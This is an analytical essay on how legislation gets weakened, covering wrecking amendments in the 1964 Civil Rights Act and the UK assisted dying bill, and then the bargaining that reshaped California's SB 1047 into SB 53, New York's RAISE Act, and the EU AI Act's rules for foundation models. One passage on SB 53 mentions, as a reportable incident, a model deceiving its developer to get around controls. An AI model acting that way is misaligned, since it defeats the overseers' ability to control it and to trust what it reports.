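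Other chambers have no such rule. In the Lords, officials can advise that an amendment is inadmissible, but only the House can decide. In the US House, the chair rules on whether an amendment is on the bill's subject and does not judge what it would do to the bill. The US House also takes no early vote on a bill's principles, so the chair has no agreed purpose to compare an amendment with. The chair's decision to allow an amendment to an American AI bill is therefore no evidence that the mover is acting in good faith.

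### Howard Smith and the word "sex"

On February 8, 1964, during the House debate on the Civil Rights Act, Howard Smith of Virginia moved to add the word "sex" to Title VII, the part that banned discrimination in employment. Smith chaired the Rules Committee and opposed all civil rights legislation. The House adopted his amendment by 168 to 133 and passed the bill two days later by 290 to 130.

According to Krimmel (2019), in *Rights by Fortune or Fight?*, many scholars, including Smith's biographer, have described the amendment as a failed attempt to sink the bill. There is good evidence for that view. Smith played the speech for laughs, reading out a letter from a woman who wanted the government to find husbands for spinsters. Nine of the ten men who spoke for the amendment later voted against the Act. The political scientist Christina Wolbrecht notes in History News Network's *The Real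 Story Behind “Because of Sex”* that Smith later claimed the amendment had been a joke, though she considers the story incomplete.

The case that Howard Smith's amendment adding sex to Title VII of the 1964 Civil Rights Act was not a wrecking amendment starts with the people who asked for it. *How "Sex" Got Into Title VII* (Freeman, 1991) traces it to the National Woman's Party, a small group that had campaigned for an Equal Rights Amendment since 1923 and lobbied for weeks to get sex into the bill. Martha Griffiths, a Michigan Democrat, was willing to propose the change but thought that Smith's name would bring in at least a hundred southern votes. Smith had sponsored the Equal Rights Amendment since 1943. In 1956 he had backed a similar change to another civil rights bill, saying that if "this iniquitous piece of legislation" was going to pass, members should do what good they could with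 it.

Freeman also compared the vote with others that week. John Dowdy, a Texas opponent of civil rights, tried to add "sex" to other parts of the bill and lost the two counted votes by 43 to 115 and 26 to 112. Shortly after Smith's amendment passed, Dowdy moved to add "age" to Title VII and lost by 94 to 123. A bloc of wreckers trying to clutter up the bill should have supported those amendments too. Southerners were too few to account for the result. Only 86 southern Democrats were present to vote against the Act two days later, so about half of the amendment's 168 votes probably came from elsewhere. Freeman concludes that they came mostly from Republicans who supported both the amendment and the Act.

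This is an inference, because the tellers counted members without recording their names. Griffiths, one of the tellers, remembered years later that most of the yes votes came from southerners and Republicans. Krimmel reached a similar conclusion by another route, finding that this coalition matched the usual pattern of support for the Equal Rights Amendment. Krimmel calls the support "sincere, not sophisticated", meaning that these members preferred a Civil Rights Act with the word in it.

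Smith fails the usual version of the intent test, since he voted against the amended bill. He probably passes the fairer version, given his record since 1943, though he may well have hoped that the amendment would cause trouble. The amendment passes the effect test because it widened the ban on discrimination and left the protection against racial discrimination intact. On this evidence, the majority that adopted it was not trying to wreck the bill, even if Smith was.

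### The assisted dying bill and wrecking by volume

Opponents can also stop a bill with a large number of amendments, none of which would do much damage alone. Supporters of the assisted dying bill say this happened to it in the House of Lords.

Kim Leadbeater, a backbench Labour MP, introduced the assisted dying bill in October 2024. MPs backed it by 330 to 275 that November and passed it in June 2025. It reached its committee stage in the Lords on November 14, 2025. *The assisted dying bill*, an analysis for the Hansard Society (England, 2025), reports that peers had tabled 1,047 amendments within a week. Nobody in the Lords can select among amendments, so peers have to debate all of them. They normally debate related ones together, but any peer can insist on a separate debate. Falconer hoped to get through ten groups on the first day, but the House got through two, containing seven amendments.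 Peers spent about three hours on one of the seven, although it was closely linked to another that they would reach later. They tabled 101 more amendments over the next few days.

The total passed 1,200, which AP's *Bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (2026) described as probably a record for a backbencher's bill. The government was neutral and would not give the bill any of its own time, though the Lords added sittings. After 14 days in committee, the bill ran out of time on April 24, 2026, before the Lords voted on whether to pass it. Parliament can carry some government bills over into the next session, but a backbencher's bill dies when the session ends.

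Euronews (2026) reported that Falconer accused the assisted dying bill's opponents of "pure obstructionism". In *Assisted Dying Bill falls in the House of Lords*, Humanists UK, which campaigned for the bill, counted nearly 1,300 proposed changes, almost 700 of them from seven opponents. One proposal would have required a pregnancy test for every applicant, including men. More than 75 hours of debate produced three minor changes.

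Opponents said they were doing the job of a revising chamber. Baroness Campbell of Surbiton told the Lords that doctors, human rights bodies and disability organisations shared the opponents' concerns, and that strengthening the safeguards was "not obstruction; it is our duty". Another peer pointed to two Lords committees that had criticised how much the bill left for ministers to decide later. Some of the scrutiny had an effect, as Falconer promised to change the bill after one peer described how people with learning disabilities might agree to an assisted death to please others.

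None of the three tests handles this well, because each examines one amendment at a time. Many of the amendments could have passed every test, but together they used up the time. A large number of amendments doesn't prove wrecking either. Peers tabled 1,224 at the committee stage of the Companies Bill in 2005–06, and that bill, which had government time, became law.

The pace of the committee stage is better evidence. The Lords would have voted on the main disputes at the next stage, report, so peers who wanted stronger safeguards in the law needed the bill to get that far. One peer who disagreed "profoundly" with parts of the bill said he had wanted it to reach report. Those who dragged out the committee stage gave up the chance to win those votes, which makes sense mainly for people who preferred no bill. That was a legitimate position, and many peers who tabled amendments had no part in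 the delay. But it is hard to believe that the peers who caused it were mainly trying to improve the bill.

In June 2026 another Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, introduced the bill again. Its text had to match the version MPs had already passed because supporters wanted to be able to use the Parliament Acts, according to the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* So MPs could not fix the problems that peers had found, except by suggesting amendments for the Lords to consider. On September 11 MPs rejected the bill at second reading by 286 to 270, according to *'Praise God': Assisted suicide Bill defeated in House of Commons* from The Christian Institute, which opposed the bill. The Lords' scrutiny may have changed some minds, or the delay may simply have given opponents another chance, and the vote count fits either explanation.

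This tactic needs a deadline and a chamber that cannot easily limit debate, so the US Senate is much more exposed to it than the House.

### Wrecking by cost

An expensive addition can do similar damage, and Westminster has long had a defence against it. Hansard (1929) records that the Speaker ruled amendments out of order that year because they "would impose a charge" on public funds. The Lords' guide warns peers that amendments adding costs beyond what the Commons has authorised are generally a waste of time.

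A wrecker can use added costs to send a bill to California's suspense file, since a single technical hire could be expensive enough to put it there. An amendment requiring state experts to test every new frontier model would look like a stronger safety measure, but it would also give the appropriations committee a respectable reason to stop the bill. Many sincere safety advocates want government testing, so the cost alone isn't evidence of the mover's intentions.

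### When the label is the tactic

Calling an amendment "wrecking" or a "poison pill" is also a way to avoid discussing it. The campaign group My Death, My Decision quoted a palliative care worker who supported the assisted dying bill and said that calling it weak "is simply a tactic because you don't agree with assisted dying". Some critics may have been using a tactic, but their views don't affect whether a six-month prognosis is reliable enough to build a law on. AI companies that asked for changes to SB 1047, the California safety bill vetoed in 2024, faced the same suspicion.

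People also make this accusation against provisions that would strengthen a bill. When the House considered adding sex discrimination to the 1956 civil rights bill, four Democratic congresswomen agreed that the amendment would "lead to its defeat". The House adopted the amendment by 115 to 83 and passed the bill anyway. Wilkerson's count of supposed killer amendments is another reason to doubt such warnings.

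Before accepting that an amendment is meant to wreck a bill, a reader should ask for its exact wording and which part of the bill it would disable. If critics claim the amendment would lose the bill its majority, they should be able to name the supporters who would leave. The mover's record also helps, especially whether they supported the same idea when it threatened no bill, as Smith did with the Equal Rights Amendment. So does the mover's response to a narrower change that would meet the stated objection. For example, if a company says a reporting deadline in an AI bill is too short, the sponsor can offer a longer one. If the company then drops its opposition, the complaint was probably genuine. If it raises a new complaint after each concession, the sponsor has good reason to stop making them, although a company can also have several honest objections to the same bill.

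## Weakening a bill to get it signed: SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

A bill's sponsor has more to gain by conceding to a governor than to a company, because a company can offer only its support, while a governor may sign the bill. California's legislature in 2024 and New York's in 2025 passed bills that would have barred developers from releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Neither state has such a ban in force today. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill, SB 1047, and a year later signed a milder successor, SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to replace its text.

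### Bargaining in the shadow of a veto

Political scientists call this kind of negotiation veto bargaining. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* reviews the standard model, in which the legislature sends a bill as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the executive either accepts it or keeps the status quo.

Suppose AI safety laws lie on a scale from 0, meaning no law, to 10, the strictest law anyone has proposed. The sponsor's ideal is 8 and the governor's is 3, and each prefers laws closer to their ideal. Having no law is three points from the governor's ideal, so the governor will sign anything up to 6, which is also three points away. A sponsor who knows this offers 6 and gets it. The governor's veto power has moved the law from 8 to 6 without being used.

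The sponsor rarely knows this much. Suppose the governor's ideal might instead be 2, in which case the governor will sign nothing above 4. An offer of 4 is certain to become law and leaves the sponsor four points short. An offer of 6 leaves the sponsor two points short if the governor signs it and eight points short if not. At even odds, offering 6 leaves the sponsor five points short on average, so 4 is the better offer. Offering 6 is better only if the sponsor is more than two-thirds sure of a signature.

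Vetoes therefore tend to happen when the two sides disagree and the legislature has misjudged what the executive will accept. Cameron counts 434 presidential vetoes between 1945 and 1992, about 2% of the bills that Congress passed. For very important bills under divided government, the rate was as high as 20%.

The model also gives the executive a reason to bluff. A governor whose ideal is 3 gains by seeming to want 2, because the sponsor then offers 4 instead of 6. According to Cameron, a president may even veto an acceptable bill to get a better one in the next round. A veto normally kills a minor bill, but Congress has often come back with a revised version of an important one.

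Most of this research concerns presidents who faced a Congress controlled by the other party. In California and New York, Democrats held both the legislature and the governorship, so the disagreement was within one party.

### SB 1047 before the concessions

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the March text, describes a strict bill. Before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or one likely to perform as well as such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out that the model would have dangerous capabilities or come close to them. A developer who could not certify this had to adopt a safety protocol and be able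 to shut the model down, and could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained.

The bill also created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would issue safety standards, review the certificates and accredit outside auditors. Operators of large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

Business groups objected at once. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, called the requirements confusing and infeasible, and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Wiener could rewrite the bill to make it clearer, but no amendment could satisfy someone who thinks the state should not legislate on AI safety.

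The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 to 1. By June it no longer included the positive safety determination and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that the Assembly was also making the bill stricter. The committee added outside audits and a requirement that, from 2028, developers get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. Its staff wrote that the bill's requirements "are not onerous", since developers already claimed to do most of what it required. They described a ban on release that applied only in extreme cases as the bare minimum Californians should expect.

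### The August 2024 amendments

On August 15 the bill came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee with a long list of amendments that Wiener had accepted, four of which mattered most. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the amendments.

The amendments dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. Those tasks were updating the computing threshold, issuing guidance and regulating auditors. The amendments kept the Board of Frontier Models to supervise the agency and expanded it from five members to nine.

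The final text let the Attorney General seek fines only for violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The June text had no such limit on fines, but it did limit injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. The final text removed the limit on injunctions. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so they would still be hard to get.

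Before the amendments, SB 1047 required a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments changed this to "reasonable care", the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the developer's position. California law already makes people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so a critic could argue that the bill now added little. But that law helps only people who have already been injured, while SB 1047 would have imposed the duty before any accident. The bill would also have required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols.

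Developers often fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on new data. Under the June text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with enough computing power took on a developer's duties. The amendments limited this to people who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, and no agency could change that figure. This protected people who build on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

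The $10 million figure also appeared in another definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Newsom, defined a "covered model derivative" to include a copy fine-tuned with less than the threshold amount of computing power, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. The definition presumably needed to cover such copies, because removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. A court might have read the clause more sensibly, but it shows how a concession in one definition can weaken another.

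Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of their protocols instead of sending them privately to the Frontier Model Division. The agency's rules for auditors became binding. Annual audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version, although developers would no longer need an auditor's certificate before release.

### Anthropic's requests and the critics' response

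Many of these changes followed a letter of July 23 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. In it Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, declined to support the bill as it stood and listed the changes that would win its support. It argued mainly that the state should not dictate or enforce the contents of a safety protocol, because nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI disaster. Instead, it proposed requiring companies to publish a protocol and be honest about it, and making them share the liability for any catastrophe to which a poor protocol contributed. Anthropic called the liability provision the core of its proposal.

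Wiener said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the version Anthropic had proposed. It now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm, the checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The company had said it would commit to supporting the bill only if it got every change, so its qualified approval after getting about half of them suggests that its objections were sincere.

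Other opponents did not change their position. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, called the bill's goal laudable but said the bill would hinder innovation and create arbitrary obstacles. A policy manager at Meta told the Los Angeles Times that the bill was "really hard" to "red line and fix", which left Wiener with no concession to offer. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill the day the amendments came out. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said the changes were "more about optics than substance", appeasing a couple of leading companies but doing little for universities and open-source developers.

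The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, with 15 members not voting, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The Senate vote was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed.

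These concessions answered people who had said what they wanted changed, but Newsom had not, so Wiener could not tell whether they would satisfy him. In Cameron's account, a president's silence is a good sign, because a president who intended to veto a bill would normally threaten to do so first and win some concessions. But Newsom's office said that it did not usually comment on pending bills and that the governor would judge this one on its merits. Because this was a routine response, Wiener could infer very little from the governor's silence.

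### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that the state had no role. Newsom mainly objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power, not by the risk they posed. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

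None of the August concessions addressed Newsom's objection that the bill focused too much on large developers. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning even narrowed that focus by removing smaller developers from the bill. If his veto message gave his real reasons, the sponsors had made their concessions to someone else when they needed to persuade him.

Regulating by size may not have been Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by computing power, and it reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If size had been his main objection, he should have liked SB 53 less than SB 1047. A more charitable explanation is that he objected to attaching heavy duties to a crude threshold. A law that only requires companies to publish documents does less damage when its threshold catches the wrong company. Newsom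 had also commissioned a report from an expert group between the two bills, which gave the second the evidence that the first had supposedly lacked.

Wiener said after the veto that companies building a powerful technology would "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. In Cameron's terms this was a second round, and the legislature had learned from the first that its offer was too high. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as much narrower than SB 1047, with "a very light-touch approach".

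| Working part | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as enacted, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, or fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations | Same, but fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
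| What they must do | Give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm; be able to shut models down; not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Same, but with "reasonable care" | Write and follow their own safety framework; no bar on release |
| What they must disclose | Protocol to the state; incidents within 72 hours | Redacted protocol and audit report to the public; incidents within 72 hours | Framework and a report on each new model; incidents within 15 days |
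| Who checks | Frontier Model Division; accredited auditors from 2028 | Government Operations Agency and a nine-member board; annual audits from 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; no audits |
| What happens on breach | Up to 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, but only after harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |

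SB 53 kept the central idea of SB 1047's paperwork, that a developer should write and publish a plan for preventing catastrophe. It also kept whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. It dropped the duty of care, the bar on release, the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers.

The bill lost more in its last weeks. The committee's list of late changes, made "to address opposition concerns", includes these:

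- An audit requirement starting in 2030 disappeared.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The Attorney General lost the power to update by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
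- Several kinds of safety incident now count only if they actually cause harm.

The last change narrows when a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. SB 1047 required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Someone who steals the weights of a dangerous model may not use them for months, which is when the state would most want to know about the theft. The definition still covers one warning sign that requires no injury, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

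The definition of catastrophe also changed. SB 1047 set the threshold at "mass casualties", without giving a number, or $500 million in damage. SB 53 sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Even after all this, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were still listed as opponents. Three other business groups, including CalChamber, wanted further amendments, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill.

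### How much of the text companies got

Anthropic's July 2024 letter makes it possible to compare what a company asked for with what it later received.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Removed, but an existing agency took over some powers | No equivalent |
| 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
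| No customer checks by cloud providers | Kept the checks | No checks |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Narrower rules | No protection for contractors |
| Exclude lawful military and intelligence operations | Not added | Excludes lawful federal activity |
| Count the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it is liable for a catastrophe | Added | No equivalent |

SB 53 is at least as close to Anthropic's request as SB 1047 was on every line but the last, the liability provision that the company had called the core of its proposal. In its August letter, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone might allow companies to "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 goes a little further than transparency by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But it sets no standard for a framework's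 quality, so a company can comply by writing a weak one and following it.

This does not prove that Anthropic wrote the law. The committee's staff attributed the bill's design to the expert group Newsom had convened, and others had made many of the same arguments. Companies' requests also sometimes fail. New York's legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, although they were regulating the same companies.

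Research on company influence has the same difficulty. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study of regulatory capture in AI. Fifteen described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews, which predate Newsom's veto, provide informed opinions about how influence works, but they cannot establish who caused a particular clause. Lobbying disclosures generally list clients, bills and total spending, but not the words a client wanted changed. Letters like Anthropic's are better evidence because they contain those words, but most companies make their requests less publicly.

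### The RAISE Act and its replacement

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when SB 53 was still in committee. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act's two versions, shows that the June version resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

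Hochul took six months to act on the RAISE Act. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, and Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace New York's text with a near copy of it. In the bargaining model this was a strong move. The companies covered by New York's bill already had to comply with California's law, so a copy would have added very little to what they were doing. Only the provisions that differed from California's could make the New York law worth having.

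The two sides reached a deal in December 2025, and Hochul signed the original bill on the understanding that legislators would pass a chapter amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the governor's memo referred to an agreement on "certain clarifications". The amendment, S 8828, repealed and replaced the entire article that the original bill had added. Legislators introduced it on January 8, 2026, according to LegiPlex, and Hochul signed it on March 27. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

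The table sets out the original terms as Cooley describes them, next to the replacement.

| Working part | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as replaced by S 8828 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, including over $5 million on one model; models distilled from frontier models also counted | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
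| What they must do | Adopt a protocol to reduce the risk of "critical harm": at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage; not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Write and follow their own framework for "catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; no bar on deployment |
| What they must disclose | Protocol; incidents within 72 hours | Framework; a report on each new model; regular summaries of risks from internal use; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
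| Who checks | State homeland security division; annual outside audit; whistleblower protections | New office in the Department of Financial Services; no audit or whistleblower section |
| What happens on breach | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

A start-up might spend $1 billion of its investors' money on training frontier models but have only $50 million in annual revenue. The original act would have applied to it in full. Under the replacement, it has to publish a short report on each model and report incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. The New York State Senate's text also allows the Attorney General to seek those fines only from a "large frontier developer", so the start-up would not face them even if it failed to report an incident.

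The original act also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one. The replacement leaves out distilled models, although they can inherit dangerous abilities with far fewer than 10^26 training operations.

The legislators did save several provisions, including the 72-hour deadline. Their law is stricter than California's on repeat violations and on how much detail a framework must contain. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them. The office that supervises them can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, which no California agency can do under SB 53. A later governor could use this power to restore some of what the sponsors lost.

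Some changes made the law stricter. The number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe fell from 100 to just over 50, and developers must now publish a report on each new model, which the original did not require. The 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is weaker than it looks, because S 8828 uses California's definition of such an incident. A developer whose model weights are stolen has no duty to report the theft within 72 hours unless somebody dies or gets hurt.

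New York's law still contains the idea that developers should take care. The legislature's introductory findings, which are not binding, state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The original act included a ban based on a similar idea.

### What a $1 million fine is worth

Companies face the full set of duties in either state only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 and a half hours of sales. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is about ten minutes of sales. New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations is a little over two days of sales for the smaller company. Under the original RAISE Act, that company could have lost about a week's revenue for a first violation and three weeks' for a later one.

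SB 1047 tied its fines to the cost of training the model. For the cheapest model it covered, a $100 million one, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as in the original RAISE Act. For a $1 billion model, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. Fines in the current laws do not increase with the cost of the model or the size of the company.

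Suppose a developer has promised in its framework to test each model for help with biological weapons. The test would delay a launch by a week, and the delay would cost the company one day's revenue. For the smallest company covered, that is $1.4 million, more than the maximum fine for a first violation. If fines were the only consideration, the company would save money by skipping the test, even if it were certain to be caught. In practice, companies also worry about their reputations, lawsuits and being fined for several violations at once, since the limit applies to each one.

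The bills also differ in when they allow fines. If the company skipped the test and released the model without causing harm, the final version of SB 1047 would have allowed no fine unless the violation created an imminent danger, though the Attorney General might have sought an injunction. Under SB 53 the company could owe up to $1 million. SB 53 is the weaker law, but it is easier to enforce in this one respect because the August amendments had removed SB 1047's fines for violations that did no harm. After a disaster, SB 1047 would have been far harsher, with fines based on training costs in addition to damages.

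### Sabotage or the price of a law

Critics can fairly describe this history as a slow defeat. Both states dropped the provision that would have stopped a dangerous release, and neither law requires an outside audit. Fines fell by 90% in New York, and by the same proportion in California during the final weeks of SB 53. Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 count at least as much against SB 53, which he signed. Hochul's proposal to substitute California's text would have given New York a law that changed almost nothing, while letting her claim credit for signing it.

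The best evidence on the other side is that both governors could have vetoed the bills, so neither needed to weaken a law to prevent one. Wiener accepted the August amendments, so they weakened the bill without being wrecking amendments, and at least some of them improved it. In 2024 he kept the duty of care and the bar on release, and California ended up with no law. The bill that became law in 2025 requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks and bans them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Before that, as Anthropic had pointed out, nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its safety protocol.

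Which description fits depends partly on the bill's purpose, as with the effect test for wrecking amendments. S 8828 effectively repealed the RAISE Act if the act was meant to keep unsafe models off the market, but mostly improved it if the aim was to let the public and the state see how companies handle risk. The original text explicitly banned unsafe deployment, so the first purpose is hard to deny.

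The argument that the bills had to be weakened to get signed also assumes that the governors would have refused anything stronger, which nobody can check. A governor has an incentive to understate what he or she would accept. Hochul started from a near copy of SB 53 but later accepted a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat offenders and a regulator with the power to make rules. Her opening offer was therefore not her limit, and legislators cannot know how much more they might have got. But Democrats could not have overridden a veto on their own, because after the 2024 elections they were one seat short of two-thirds of the State Senate.

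Illinois gives a further reason to doubt that every concession was necessary. Its July 2026 law, SB 315, requires the yearly independent audits that California and New York dropped. The audit duty that California's legislators removed would have started in 2030, two years after the one in Illinois. The Illinois law counts against the claim that audits are too much for a governor to sign now. It does not show that Newsom would have signed a bill with audits in 2025, because by 2026 companies were already complying with California's law and an audit was a smaller step. It may even support sponsors who accept a weak law in the hope of adding to it later, although here a different state added the audits.

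## Rewriting in closed negotiations: foundation models in the EU AI Act

In California and New York, anyone can compare the dated versions of a bill and see what its sponsor gave up. Outsiders have no such record of the trilogue, the closed negotiation that settles the final text of an EU law. During the AI Act's trilogue in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy fought binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

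A government can weaken a law at this stage without proposing an amendment. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency, Spain at the time, negotiates with Parliament on behalf of all the governments. Officials from each country meet in working parties and tell the presidency what their ministers will accept. If too many of them object to a clause, the presidency can no longer promise it to Parliament, because the Council might reject the deal. Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the law. Even without a vote, their objection carried almost as much weight as a governor's veto threat.

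Governments can also circulate position papers to show how far they will go. Late in the talks, they can hold out for a package deal that settles several disputes at once by trading one against another.

### From one set of duties to two tiers

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use and had no rules for models that can serve almost any purpose. The Council's drafts changed over the next two years, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The first left general-purpose AI out unless somebody put it to a regulated use. A draft from France's presidency added some duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk system, and the Czech presidency then proposed applying all the high-risk duties to it.

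Parliament went further after the success of ChatGPT. In June 2023 it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, set duties for every foundation model, including open-source ones. Before release, developers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They also had to examine training data for bias, test the model throughout development and register it in an EU database.

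Parliament had given up this uniform approach by the trilogue of October 24. The negotiators were moving towards two tiers, with light duties for all models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Spain's draft of November 5 required all developers to supply technical documentation and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and meet auditing requirements. The negotiators still disagreed about who would define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law taking effect, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself because it would determine which companies had the heavier duties.

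On November 9, at a Council working party, France, Germany and Italy opposed the plans. The next day, Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting because Spain no longer had a clear mandate, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have put the Act's chances that day at 10% at most. A few days later he thought they were about even.

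### "Mandatory self-regulation"

On November 18 Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). It was a non-paper, an informal document that sets out a position without formally committing anyone to it. The governments said they had welcomed the Act from the beginning. Their main argument was that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". The same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, and on this view the law should regulate the screening, because only that use can keep somebody from getting a job. The governments also objected to putting "un-tested norms" into law and wanted European developers to have room to grow. The Decoder reported that Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to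 compete at the top level.

The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of statutory duties. Each developer would have to make available a model card covering details such as the model's size, intended uses, known limits and the results of bias and security tests. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and the authorities would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the code and did not correct the problem, the EU could create them after an observation period and an impact assessment. This would have given companies another chance to lobby before anyone faced a fine.

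The governments also opposed having two tiers, which is puzzling if they only wanted to protect France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, because the heavier duties would at first have fallen mainly on American companies. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the governments argued that exempting smaller developers would undermine trust in the security of their products. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also hoped to grow large enough for the upper tier to apply to them, which probably made it worth opposing in advance.

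An unnamed Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Another critic, Jascha Bareis, argued in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) that regulating only uses would put the costs of compliance and liability on the thousands of businesses and public agencies that build on foundation models, rather than on the few companies that make them. A flaw in one model could also spread into all the products built on it. Bareis overstated the case in saying that the proposal had no external check and no sanctions, since the governments allowed for both, though neither was certain to happen.

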